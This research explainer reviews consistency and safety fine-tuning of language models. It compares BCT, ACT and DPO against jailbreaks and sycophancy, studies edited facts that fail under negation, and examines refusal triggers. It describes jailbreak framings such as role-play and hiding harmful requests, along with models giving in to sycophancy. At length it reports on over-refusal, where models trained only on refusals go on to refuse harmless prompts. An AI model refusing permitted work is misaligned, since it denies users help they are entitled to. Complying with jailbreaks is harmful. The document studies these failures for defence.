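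In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well. In the dog example, a model that relied only on the word "chicken" would do well on training data with many questions about chicken and none about bones.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) ran the equivalent experiment on text in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates.

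They then attacked each model in two ways. A synonym error occurs when replacing any number of words with near-synonyms changes a correct answer. An antonym error occurs when replacing a single word with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. For example, BERT correctly classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. After the attack changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of them, BERT still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

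The main defense they tested was SAFER, which randomly replaces words with near-synonyms throughout training. The table also includes two other methods, A2T and a version of the researchers' own balanced training. Each cell gives the synonym errors first and the antonym errors second:

| Training | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI | BERT, QQP | RoBERTa, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% / 57.5% | 30.9% / 55.9% | 21.2% / 44.9% | 18.9% / 40.5% |
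| SAFER | 10.6% / 63.3% | 10.0% / 67.2% | 4.8% / 50.1% | 4.9% / 46.1% |
| A2T | 21.7% / 56.5% | 19.8% / 56.8% | 14.7% / 36.3% | 13.0% / 42.4% |
| Balanced (triplet) | 25.7% / 34.3% | 27.5% / 33.0% | 15.7% / 16.2% | 16.9% / 13.0% |

SAFER cut synonym errors by more than two thirds in every case, but antonym errors always rose, by about 6 points for BERT on MNLI and 11 for RoBERTa. Ordinary accuracy barely reflected this rise, falling from 84.0% to 83.8% for BERT on MNLI and by 1.6 points for RoBERTa. Smaller training batches lowered synonym errors further and raised antonym errors further, which Chen and colleagues attributed to overfitting on the synonyms.

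However, most of the antonym errors were there before SAFER. After ordinary training, BERT already missed 57.5% of the antonym changes on MNLI. Some of the answers counted as errors are also correct, because an antonym doesn't always change the label. For example, changing "great" to "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" doesn't change whether the text supports having outdoor activities. Chen and colleagues chose tasks and examples where this would be rare, leaving out MNLI's neutral pairs and QQP's non-duplicates, but a more invariant model would still be marked wrong for some correct answers. When they added or removed negation instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

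The choice of synonyms may explain part of the result. SAFER replaced words with others whose GloVe embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. GloVe builds embeddings from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be similar. If some of SAFER's "synonyms" were opposites, the training directly taught the model to ignore the difference between them.

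Balanced Adversarial Training, or BAT, adds the missing half. For each example x, it makes one version with synonyms, xₛ, and one with antonyms, xₐ. The triplet form of the loss is

L = −log p(y | x) + λ max( 0, d(x, xₛ) + m − d(x, xₐ) )

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations, λ is a weight and m is a margin, which Chen and colleagues set to 1. The second term pulls the synonym version towards the original and pushes the antonym version away. It reaches zero once the antonym version is at least m further from the original than the synonym version is. A constant representation would make both distances zero and leave a penalty of λ, so this loss also discourages constant answers.

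Compared with ordinary training, BAT lowered both kinds of error in all four cases, with little change in accuracy. But it left far more synonym errors than SAFER did, and on QQP it reduced RoBERTa's synonym error rate only from 18.9% to 16.9%. BAT's training antonyms and the test antonyms also both came from WordNet, a dictionary database. The experiment does not show whether a model trained this way would detect a changed number, a different unit or the word "bones".

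### Whether the trade-off is necessary

A perfect classifier makes neither error, so a model doesn't logically have to trade one for the other. Jacobsen and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies its input by a matrix, to make a similar point in their 2019 paper. The matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any change in the input, so this value limits how sensitive the model can be. The smallest is the least it stretches any change, and if it is zero, the model misses some changes completely. A designer can set the two values independently.

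Training for invariance within a fixed radius forces a trade-off when the distance measure doesn't track meaning. Text training can avoid this because a developer can choose rewrites by their meaning. Results from A2T, a more traditional form of adversarial training that searches for harmful synonym swaps, support the view that the method matters. A2T reduced synonym errors in all four comparisons, while antonym errors changed by only about a point on MNLI. On QQP, antonym errors rose by 2 points for RoBERTa and fell by almost 9 for BERT. However, these figures seem to come from single runs, and A2T removed fewer synonym errors than SAFER. In three of the four comparisons, A2T may simply have had a weaker version of the same effect. BERT on QQP doesn't fit that explanation because both kinds of error fell clearly.

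Another way to look for a trade-off between sensitivity and invariance is to train models to notice changes that matter, then test whether they still handle paraphrases consistently. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, gave BERT and RoBERTa extra training on pairs of sentences. In half the pairs, a "not" had been added or removed so that the second sentence no longer followed naturally from the first. They tested the models on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation, with a paraphrase of each passage and versions whose meaning has been changed. After the extra training, the share of questions that the larger BERT answered correctly for both the original passage and the version with the negation removed rose from 13.6% to 25.5%. The same measure for paraphrases barely changed, from 45.7% to 45.2%. The larger BERT therefore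 became more sensitive to this change in meaning with almost no loss of invariance, but the smaller BERT showed no such gain in sensitivity.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports that the two kinds of training can help each other. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained some reward models only on changes that should affect the score, such as making an answer better or worse in substance. Reward models that were also trained on changes that should not affect the score were significantly more robust.

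### Edited facts that survive negation

Model editing provides a more recent example of an answer that stays the same when it should change. An editing method alters a small part of a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual prompt. In one standard example, an edit changes the model's answer to the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" from French to English.

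Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. After each edit, they asked for the fact again with "is not" in place of "is". English should now be the one answer that the model avoids. They also tried the reverse, editing the model with "is not English" and then asking with "is". For Llama, the edited model gave the target answer this often, with the range across the nine methods:

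| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked with "is" | Edited with "is", asked with "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked with "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 76–86% |
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 82–92% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 67–82% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 34–56% |

Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong for Wiki-Counterfact. On that dataset, the model rarely gave the edited answer when the prompt contained "is not", although editing with "is not English" still often made it say English. The edits also succeeded less often there.

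The way these methods work accounts for much of the failure. They find the word whose internal state most influences the answer, usually the last word of the subject, here "Darrieux". They then change the weights W of one layer by an amount Δ so that

(W + Δ)k ≈ m

where k is the state at "Darrieux" going into the layer, and m is a state that leads the model to say English. Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so k is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit therefore has the same effect at that point in both cases, and the model can tell them apart only through what it computes at the later words. The editing objective gives it no reason to do so.

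Other evidence also suggests that the new fact is tied to particular words. When Liu and colleagues asked the edited Qwen whether the new statement was true or false, it was right only 27 to 37% of the time on Multi-Counterfact. That is below chance, which suggests the model often still relied on the old fact.

Editing probably isn't responsible for every failure under negation, since unedited models make similar mistakes. Rezaei and Blanco cite earlier work in which BERT often completes both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". Some of the apparent errors may also come from what the model already knew. If Darrieux's language is French, as it was before the edit, "English" is a correct way to finish "is not".

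Model editing differs from invariance training in that its objective doesn't compare two wordings and its target is a new answer, whereas consistency training usually keeps an old one. The two are related in how researchers judge success. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes three measures: whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question, whether it does so for paraphrases, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. An edit that linked "Darrieux" to "English" regardless of the rest of the sentence could do well on all three, since paraphrases contain the name and unrelated questions don't. Pres and colleagues suggest a training rule that would cover the missing case. If two statements contradict each other, the model's verdicts on them should too.

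### Tests of current language models

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how paraphrase training affects a current language model's response to meaning-changing edits. Studies of such training usually score models only on rewordings that keep the meaning. *RoParQ* (2025), for example, fine-tuned open models on paraphrased questions and used a score based on agreement across paraphrases. By that score, small models became about as consistent as larger ones.

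The closest comparison is *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which applied four consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training made the models less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence. This shows that the models did not learn when a cue was useful. It doesn't show that they would miss an edit to the question that changes the right answer, because a user's suggestion doesn't change the right answer.

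Tests of models without this training give mixed results. The frontier models in the medical study by Chandak and colleagues reacted strongly when a patient's preference was reversed. But *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that both open and commercial closed models struggle to give a suitable alternative when a prompt contains "not". A model tends to fall back on one default alternative, which works well unless the prompt rules out that answer.

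Materials for a before-and-after test already exist. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes ProbVAA, a 2024 collection of political statements with both paraphrases and reversed versions. CondaQA could serve the same purpose for questions about a passage.

Such a test would need to measure probabilities as well as final answers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) measured both and found that adding "not" consistently shifted the models' probabilities, even where the final answer was still wrong. If "not" lowers the probability of "dog" from 90% to 60%, the word has had an effect, but the model's answer is still "dog". Paraphrase training could shrink that drop to almost nothing, and a test that recorded only the answers would miss this.

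## Over-refusal after consistency training

Suppose a model correctly refuses to write a film scene built around a request for bomb-making instructions, but also refuses the same scene when the request is for a bread recipe. It has failed to respond to a change that matters, because the second request is harmless. It has also responded to framing that it should have ignored, since it would have given the recipe if asked directly.

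Irpan and colleagues found that consistency training, which is meant to stop models from reacting to a prompt's framing, can make them refuse harmless prompts because of their framing. After bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted nearly all the jailbreaks in one test, but it also refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks.

### How BCT works

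In a blog post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues describe BCT in four steps, which look like this for a question about dogs:

1. Take a clean prompt, "Can my dog eat cooked chicken bones?"
2. Record the model's response, for example "No, cooked bones can splinter."
3. Add a cue to make the wrapped prompt, "I'm fairly sure the answer is yes. Can my dog eat cooked chicken bones?"
4. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the wrapped prompt.

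If the recorded response consists of the words y₁ to yₙ, the last step minimizes

− Σⱼ log p( yⱼ | t(x), y₁ … yⱼ₋₁ )

The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the recorded words after the wrapped prompt. Irpan and colleagues made one pass through the data.

They used fresh responses from the model itself for two reasons. Developers often reuse answers that an older model or a human expert wrote, and these may follow rules the developers have since changed. The reused answers may also be worse than those the new model could give, so training on them could make it less capable.

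### How ACT works

ACT changes how the model processes the wrapped prompt and does not train on responses. The idea came from activation patching, in which researchers record a model's internal activations on one prompt and paste them in while it processes another. Irpan and colleagues pasted activations from clean prompts into Gemma 2 2B while it processed questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

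Patching isn't practical in normal use, because it requires a clean version of every prompt. ACT therefore trains the model to produce similar activations by itself. Let hᵢₗ(x; θ) be the activations at position i and layer l when a model with weights θ reads the prompt x, and let θ₀ be the weights before training. The loss is the average, over layers and positions, of

‖ hᵢₗ( t(x); θ ) − sg[ hᵢₗ( x; θ₀ ) ] ‖²

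This is the squared distance between the activations on the wrapped prompt and the original activations on the clean one. "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means training treats the clean activations as a fixed target.

The two prompts have different lengths, so the researchers had to choose which positions to compare. Training on all positions made the model's behavior diverge, so they used only the longest ending that the two prompts share. In the dog example, the cue comes first, so the shared ending contains the whole question. The activations there can still reflect the cue because the model has already processed it.

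If the wrapping continues after the request, the shared ending may contain only the fixed symbols that close the user's turn, which leaves much less to match. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes this as the usual case in practice. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter shared ending makes ACT less effective against jailbreaks that add text at the end. This may also help explain why ACT matched BCT at reducing sycophancy but stopped fewer jailbreaks.

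### The jailbreak experiment

Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection and wrapped each one in several kinds of misleading framing, such as a role-play or a long list of innocent requests that hid the harmful one. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on how readily the model initially refused.

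They also trained models in two other ways for comparison:

- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. Here the preferred response was the model's refusal of the clean request, and the rejected one was its answer to the wrapped request. Like BCT, DPO trains the model towards the refusal, but it also pushes the model away from the harmful answer.
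- Stale-data training is ordinary fine-tuning on responses from an older model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the responses came from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The researchers then measured the attack success rate on two sets of jailbreaks. One was built from ClearHarm, a collection of plainly harmful requests, and the other came from WildguardTest. For over-refusal, they used 86 harmless prompts from XSTest, which contain alarming words, and 105 from WildJailbreak, which look like jailbreaks. These were the results for a May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode switched off:

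| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Stale data | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT and DPO gave the strongest protection against jailbreaks but also caused the most refusals of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The problem isn't specific to consistency training, since DPO and training on an older model's responses also increased over-refusal. BCT trains on the model's own fresh responses, but this didn't prevent the problem, and BCT caused more refusals of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts than training on the older model's responses did.

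ACT had little effect on the WildJailbreak prompts, but it stopped far fewer attacks than BCT. Combining the two gave almost the same result as BCT alone. Averaged over the two tests in each category, the combined model had an attack success rate of 6.6% and answered 75.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 5.7% and 75.5% for BCT. The researchers suspect that BCT dominated because the best weight for the ACT loss was very small.

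### Results on the Gemma models

The cost of BCT was much smaller on the four Gemma models, Google's openly available family. Each cell gives the figure before and after BCT:

| Model | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% → 2.1% | 39.2% → 16.8% | 69.8% → 67.4% | 95.2% → 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% → 3.5% | 44.4% → 17.4% | 74.4% → 72.1% | 93.3% → 90.5% |
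| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% → 33.7% | 51.4% → 20.3% | 89.5% → 86.0% | 98.1% → 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% → 11.0% | 55.5% → 18.4% | 93.0% → 93.0% | 97.1% → 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% → 2.9% | 47.2% → 8.4% | 89.5% → 77.9% | 98.1% → 73.1% |

Gemma 3 27B answered 93.0% of the XSTest prompts both before and after training. The two Gemma 2 models resisted ClearHarm attacks about as well as Gemini did, but the share of harmless prompts they answered fell by only two or three percentage points. A model can therefore learn to resist jailbreaks without a large rise in over-refusal. However, Gemini resisted the WildguardTest attacks better than any Gemma model, so some of its extra over-refusal may reflect stronger training.

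For every model, the share of prompts answered fell more on WildJailbreak than on XSTest, though the difference was tiny for Gemma 2. This is the expected result if BCT mainly taught the models to refuse prompts written like jailbreaks. But Gemini's fall on XSTest suggests a broader tendency to refuse.

ACT looks better on the Gemma models than on Gemini. On Gemma 2 27B, it cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 71.3% to 13.5%, and the model answered slightly more harmless prompts than before. Irpan and colleagues found this increase surprising because ACT had trained only on harmful requests. They speculate that ACT teaches the model to be cautious about judging a request harmful, so it misses some jailbreaks but rarely mistakes a harmless prompt for a harmful one.

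Another possibility is that the measure favors ACT. After ACT, Gemini more often dodged harmful requests, playing the requested role without giving any useful information. The over-refusal tests recorded only whether a model refused. If ACT also made the model dodge harmless requests, some of those dodges may have counted as answers.

### Why sycophancy training looked safer

The same methods seemed to do little harm when the researchers used them against sycophancy. They trained the models on questions with a wrong suggestion from the user and tested them on MMLU exam questions. BCT raised the share of questions on which the models resisted a wrong suggestion by 3 to 13 percentage points, while accuracy on the original questions changed by between −1.2 and +1.8 points. ACT had similar benefits on the Gemma models, but on Gemini it raised resistance by only 0.7 points and lowered accuracy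 by 2.5. Training Gemini on stale data, in the form of answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, did far more damage, reducing its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* also reports that accuracy remained stable after sycophancy training, with MMLU scores across five open models staying within 1.5 points of their starting values after BCT and ACT. ACT almost eliminated the influence of users' wrong suggestions on a set of new questions, while BCT left about 78% of it. But Africa and Mani found that in models that started out strongly sycophantic, sycophancy rose on average after either method.

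One likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that the targets in the sycophancy data varied by question, while every target in the jailbreak data was a refusal.

The comparison is also less fair than it looks because the tests differed. Irpan and colleagues checked for side effects of sycophancy training on exam questions without user suggestions. A model could learn to reject all suggestions and still do well on these questions. For jailbreak training, they used a much harder test, harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. An equivalent test for sycophancy would use questions where the user's suggestion is right.

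General benchmarks can miss over-refusal almost completely. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) gives an example from diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing them in order. Two defenses that add text to the prompt kept refusals below 1% on average across tests of science, mathematics and programming, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

Jailbreak training also looks fairly safe for the Gemma 3 models when judged only by MMLU. After BCT, Gemma 3 4B scored 65.9%, the same as its original score in the sycophancy experiments, and Gemma 3 27B scored 82.7%, up from 81.4%. Gemini scored 85.4%, compared with 90.3% originally. If the researchers ran MMLU the same way in both experiments, jailbreak training also reduced Gemini's general accuracy.

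### Training only on refusals

The filter on the jailbreak data was meant to keep BCT from training the model to give harmful answers. As a result, though, every training prompt was harmful, looked like a jailbreak and had a refusal as its target.

Several rules fit such data equally well. The model could learn to refuse harmful requests in any framing, which is what the developer wants. It could also learn to refuse anything framed like a jailbreak, or to refuse more often in general. These rules differ only on harmless prompts, and the training set has none, so the training loss is the same for all of them.

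A developer can separate them by adding harmless wrapped prompts. With H for the harmful requests, B for the harmless ones and r for a refusal, the loss becomes

E over x in H of [ −log p( r | t(x) ) ] + E over x in B of [ −log p( y₀(x) | t(x) ) ]

Here y₀(x) is the model's original answer to the clean harmless request. A model that refused everything framed like a jailbreak would do badly on the second term.

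Irpan and colleagues left such prompts out to compare the methods in isolation. They note that developers normally include them, and they expect that a suitable mixture would fix the over-refusal, but they did not test this.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested the idea with a method similar to BCT. They took jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and had two Llama 3 models respond to each one 64 times. They kept the jailbreaks that worked on some attempts and failed on others, and used one of the safe responses to each as the training target, so the method needs no clean version of the prompt. They trained one group of models only on these jailbreaks, and another on the same jailbreaks alternating with an equal number of harmless prompts that were framed like jailbreaks and paired with helpful answers. A control group was trained only on ordinary harmless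 prompts.

Each cell gives the result for Llama 3 8B first and Llama 3.2 3B second. The "random" rows used a random half of the available jailbreaks, and the "hardest" rows used the half that had worked most often:

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Refused, harmless but framed like jailbreaks | Refused, ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% / 20.1% | 22.4% / 14.3% | 4.5% / 5.1% |
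| Control | 12.8% / 11.8% | 32.4% / 17.6% | 4.7% / 4.1% |
| Jailbreaks only, random | 3.1% / 0.9% | 78.6% / 91.4% | 35.7% / 43.5% |
| Jailbreaks only, hardest | 2.1% / 1.1% | 83.8% / 90.0% | 32.0% / 55.1% |
| Mixed, random | 7.9% / 6.8% | 30.0% / 52.4% | 16.7% / 13.7% |
| Mixed, hardest | 5.1% / 3.4% | 49.0% / 66.2% | 14.3% / 19.0% |

Training only on jailbreaks made both models refuse most harmless prompts with similar framing. Refusals rose much less in the control group, so fine-tuning in general can't account for the effect. Adding harmless prompts while keeping the harmful half of the data the same greatly reduced these unnecessary refusals. This is strong evidence that one-sided data causes over-refusal, at least in this kind of training.

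The models also refused many more ordinary harmless prompts without jailbreak framing, so they had evidently learned more than to refuse prompts with that framing. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced these refusals too, even though all of the added prompts were framed like jailbreaks.

But the mixture only partly solved the problem. The 3B model still refused more than half of the harmless prompts framed like jailbreaks. The 8B model with random jailbreaks did best, refusing 30.0%. A control model with the same amount of training refused 30.5%, so on this test the mixture removed all the over-refusal that the jailbreaks had caused. On similar prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix, the same 8B model refused 39.8%, compared with 24.2% for the control.

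The choice of jailbreaks also mattered. In the mixed groups, training on the hardest half gave better protection but caused more over-refusal than training on a random half. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a broader range of jailbreaks teaches the model to make finer distinctions. Irpan and colleagues' filter also favored successful jailbreaks by removing every one the model had already refused. Keeping some of the failed ones might therefore reduce over-refusal, though neither group tested this with BCT.

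One-sided training can also make a model refuse too little. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to stay calm and keep helping when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The model became calmer, but the attack success rate on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. The training had rewarded continuing to help under pressure, which is the wrong response to a jailbreak.

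### How the researchers chose and tested the models

Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and reported only the best run. They chose it by the harmonic mean of a safety score S and a helpfulness score H:

F₁ = 2SH / (S + H)

This formula gives more weight to gains in the lower score than to gains in the higher one. On the final tests, the original Gemini resisted 42.5% of attacks on average and answered 93.8% of harmless prompts. From that starting point, a one-point gain in safety raises F₁ by about as much as a five-point gain in helpfulness.

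The selected BCT model resisted 94.3% of attacks and answered 75.5% of harmless prompts, for an F₁ of 83.9. A milder version that resisted 75% and answered 90% would have scored 81.8. The researchers chose the model using separate validation data, so these figures only illustrate the selection rule. They report that some other BCT runs affected both safety and helpfulness less. A developer whose users rarely attempt jailbreaks might well prefer one of those.

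Some of the results are uncertain because the test sets are small. On XSTest, Gemini's fall from 89.5% to 77.9% is a difference of ten prompts out of 86. If the two sets of answers were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. ACT's fall on the same test was seven prompts, which chance could more easily explain. The fall on WildJailbreak after BCT was about 26 prompts out of 105, far too many to attribute to chance. Gemma 3 27B's score on XSTest did not change, but its 95% confidence interval is 87.2% to 97.7%, so a modest rise in over-refusal could have gone unnoticed.

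A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response was a refusal. When the researchers checked 104 of its judgments on harmless prompts, they agreed with 79%. This probably understates the judge's accuracy, because they picked prompts on which it had rated two similar models differently. Errors at this rate could hide small differences between methods, but they are unlikely to explain a fall of 25 points unless the judge treated the BCT model's responses differently from the others.

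The prompts are also unusual by design, so Gemini answering 73.1% of them doesn't mean it would refuse a quarter of everyday requests. Irpan and colleagues did not measure refusals on a representative sample of such requests.

### Later tests of BCT against jailbreaks

BCT had very different results in later studies. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, it had almost no effect on jailbreaks. Across five open models, the average attack success rate on ClearHarm was 35% before BCT and 36% after it. The researchers had applied the same kind of filter to 400 harmful requests, which left 65 to 175 depending on the model. They checked for side effects with general benchmarks, which would not have shown whether the models refused more look-alike prompts.

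Han and colleagues saw the opposite problem. They trained three open models on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, again with refusals as the targets. BCT cut the success of a fixed set of jailbreaks from between 32% and 38% to 4% or less. But two of the models lost much of their general ability, and the third became much worse at following instructions:

| Model | GPQA-Diamond (science) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) |
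|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9% → 39.4% | 89.2% → 87.6% | 84.3% → 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% → 16.7% | 80.8% → 57.4% | 84.1% → 76.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.6% → 3.5% | 90.6% → 6.8% | 74.1% → 10.2% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. A score of 3.5% means that gpt-oss-20b usually failed to give a usable answer. Han and colleagues report that BCT made this model refuse harmless requests far more often, which may account for much of the fall, but they do not say how many of the lost answers were refusals.

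Heavier training is one possible cause. Irpan and colleagues made one pass through their data, while Han and colleagues made five to nine and used far fewer distinct requests. However, refusal-only data doesn't always have such severe effects, since their on-policy method left gpt-oss-20b close to its original scores in science and mathematics.

### Whether the models ignore too much

Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might generalize wrongly by "ignoring too much information" in a prompt, but say they found only a small impact on instruction-following, one of the abilities they would most expect to suffer. In their results section, however, they report that BCT and DPO "substantially decrease" Gemini's scores on XSTest and WildJailbreak, which they describe there as measures of instruction-following. "Small" is a fair description of the results for ACT and for BCT on Gemma 2, but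 not for BCT on Gemini. The blog post similarly gives the fall in ClearHarm attacks in the text but shows the worse results on harmless prompts only in a chart.

Over-refusal is also poor evidence about whether a model ignores too much. If Gemini had learned to ignore the framing of a jailbreak, it would have answered the harmless request inside. Its refusals suggest that the framing had become a reason to refuse. A measurement on Gemma 3 4B is consistent with this, although it comes from the sycophancy runs. During BCT, the model's activations on clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, even as its responses became more alike. So BCT can make a model respond as if the wrapping were absent without making it process the two prompts in the same way.

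IFEval is a better test of the warning because it uses a program to check whether the model still follows details in the prompt, such as a word limit or a required format. Qwen3-4B's results in the table above most closely match what Irpan and colleagues feared. Its science and mathematics scores hardly changed after BCT, but the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 84.3% to 45.3%. The model may have become less responsive to instructions, or it may have started refusing some of the prompts. Counting the refusals among its IFEval responses would help separate the two explanations.

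## Harmless words that come to trigger refusals

Most words in a harmful request are harmless. "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" asks for help with a deception, but "Can you help me" is an ordinary polite opening, and most people who make videos aren't deceiving anyone. Refusal fine-tuning pairs the whole request with a refusal, without marking "fake" as the reason. The model may learn to refuse partly because of the polite opening or the word "video", and then refuse harmless requests that contain either.

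Xue and colleagues, who give this example, define a refusal trigger as what is left of a harmful training prompt once the words that directly signal harm are removed. The trigger can be an action, such as making a video, or a turn of phrase.

### How the refusal spreads

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives each prompt a score s and refuses with probability σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where

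s = b + w(help) + w(video) + w(fake)

Each weight w counts only if its phrase is in the prompt, while b counts for every prompt. At the start, b is −5 and the weights are zero, so the model refuses 0.7% of the time. Training it to refuse the testimonial request means minimizing −log σ(s). The gradient of this loss is the same for b and all three weights, because each adds to s in the same way, so all four rise together. Once each has risen by 2, the results are:

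| Prompt | Score | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" | −3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 3 | 95% |
| "Can you help me create a video?" | −3 + 2 + 2 = 1 | 73% |
| A prompt with none of the three phrases | −3 | 5% |

A real language model has already learned that fakes are more suspect than videos, so the words won't contribute so evenly to a refusal. But the loss on this prompt depends only on their total contribution.

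Harmless training examples can correct the division, some better than others. Training the model to answer "Can you help me create a video?" lowers b and the weights for "help" and "video", so the refusal comes to depend on the weight for "fake". Training it to name the primary colors lowers only b.

A small rise similar to the one in the last row also occurs in real training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, researchers trained a small Qwen model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. Partway through training, the model assigned a probability of about 10% to refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

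### Testing the triggers

Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the triggers. It listed the harmless events in each harmful prompt, then rewrote the prompt to keep those events and remove the harm. They then gave GPT-4o the rewritten prompt and repeated the extraction if it refused to answer.

One of their harmful prompts asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The trigger asks how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels:

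- Level 1 keeps every object and action and changes only the wording.
- Level 2 can drop one element, in this case the word "legally".
- Level 3 can drop anything, which here gives "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

The main model was an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, which rarely refused anything at the start. The training loss was

L = α × (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless prompts with answers)

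so α = 1 means training on refusals alone. The model refused this share of the harmless test prompts:

| Test prompts | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The dramatic results for α = 1 are weak evidence for triggers, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would produce nearly the same column, and the experiment included no unrelated harmless prompts for comparison. The last column, where the training data included harmless examples, is more informative because refusals fell from 71% to 45% as the prompts moved further from the harmful originals.

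Refusal rates can fall from level to level partly because the prompts get vaguer and milder. In a second experiment, Llama 2 refused 94.7% of the triggers and 61.9% of the level 3 prompts after refusal-only training. Before the training, it already refused the triggers more often, at 22.2% compared with 3.2% for the level 3 prompts.

All of these test prompts also came from harmful prompts in the training set, so they show how far refusals spread from prompts the model has trained on, but not how often users would include a trigger by accident.

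Xue and colleagues also compared Llama 2's internal state at the end of everyday requests, taken from a collection called Koala, with its states for the triggers. The requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the requests it answered were. This fits their explanation, but the state at the end of a prompt probably also reflects the response the model is about to give. Since the model refused nearly all the triggers, any other prompt it was about to refuse might produce a similar state, whatever its wording.

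### Matched and generic harmless examples

If triggers cause over-refusal, the best harmless training examples should be the triggers themselves, paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Each cell gives the result for the uncensored Llama 3 first and an uncensored Qwen2.5 7B second:

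| Test | Before training | Refusals + Alpaca | Refusals + matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts refused* | | | |
| Koala, everyday requests | 5.0% / 3.3% | 57.2% / 43.3% | 21.1% / 15.0% |
| JBench-B, harmless counterparts of harmful requests | 10% / 6% | 96% / 90% | 56% / 75% |
| GSM-8K, grade-school mathematics | 0% / 0% | 95.75% / 30.4% | 0.99% / 0% |
| SQL-1K, database tasks | 0.8% / 0% | 99.1% / 74.1% | 5.4% / 0.8% |
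| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% / 10.4% | 99.9% / 99.6% | 59.2% / 51.6% |
| *Harmful prompts fulfilled* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% / 90.7% | 1.4% / 0.5% | 8.0% / 4.9% |
| JBench-H | 80% / 78% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 1% |
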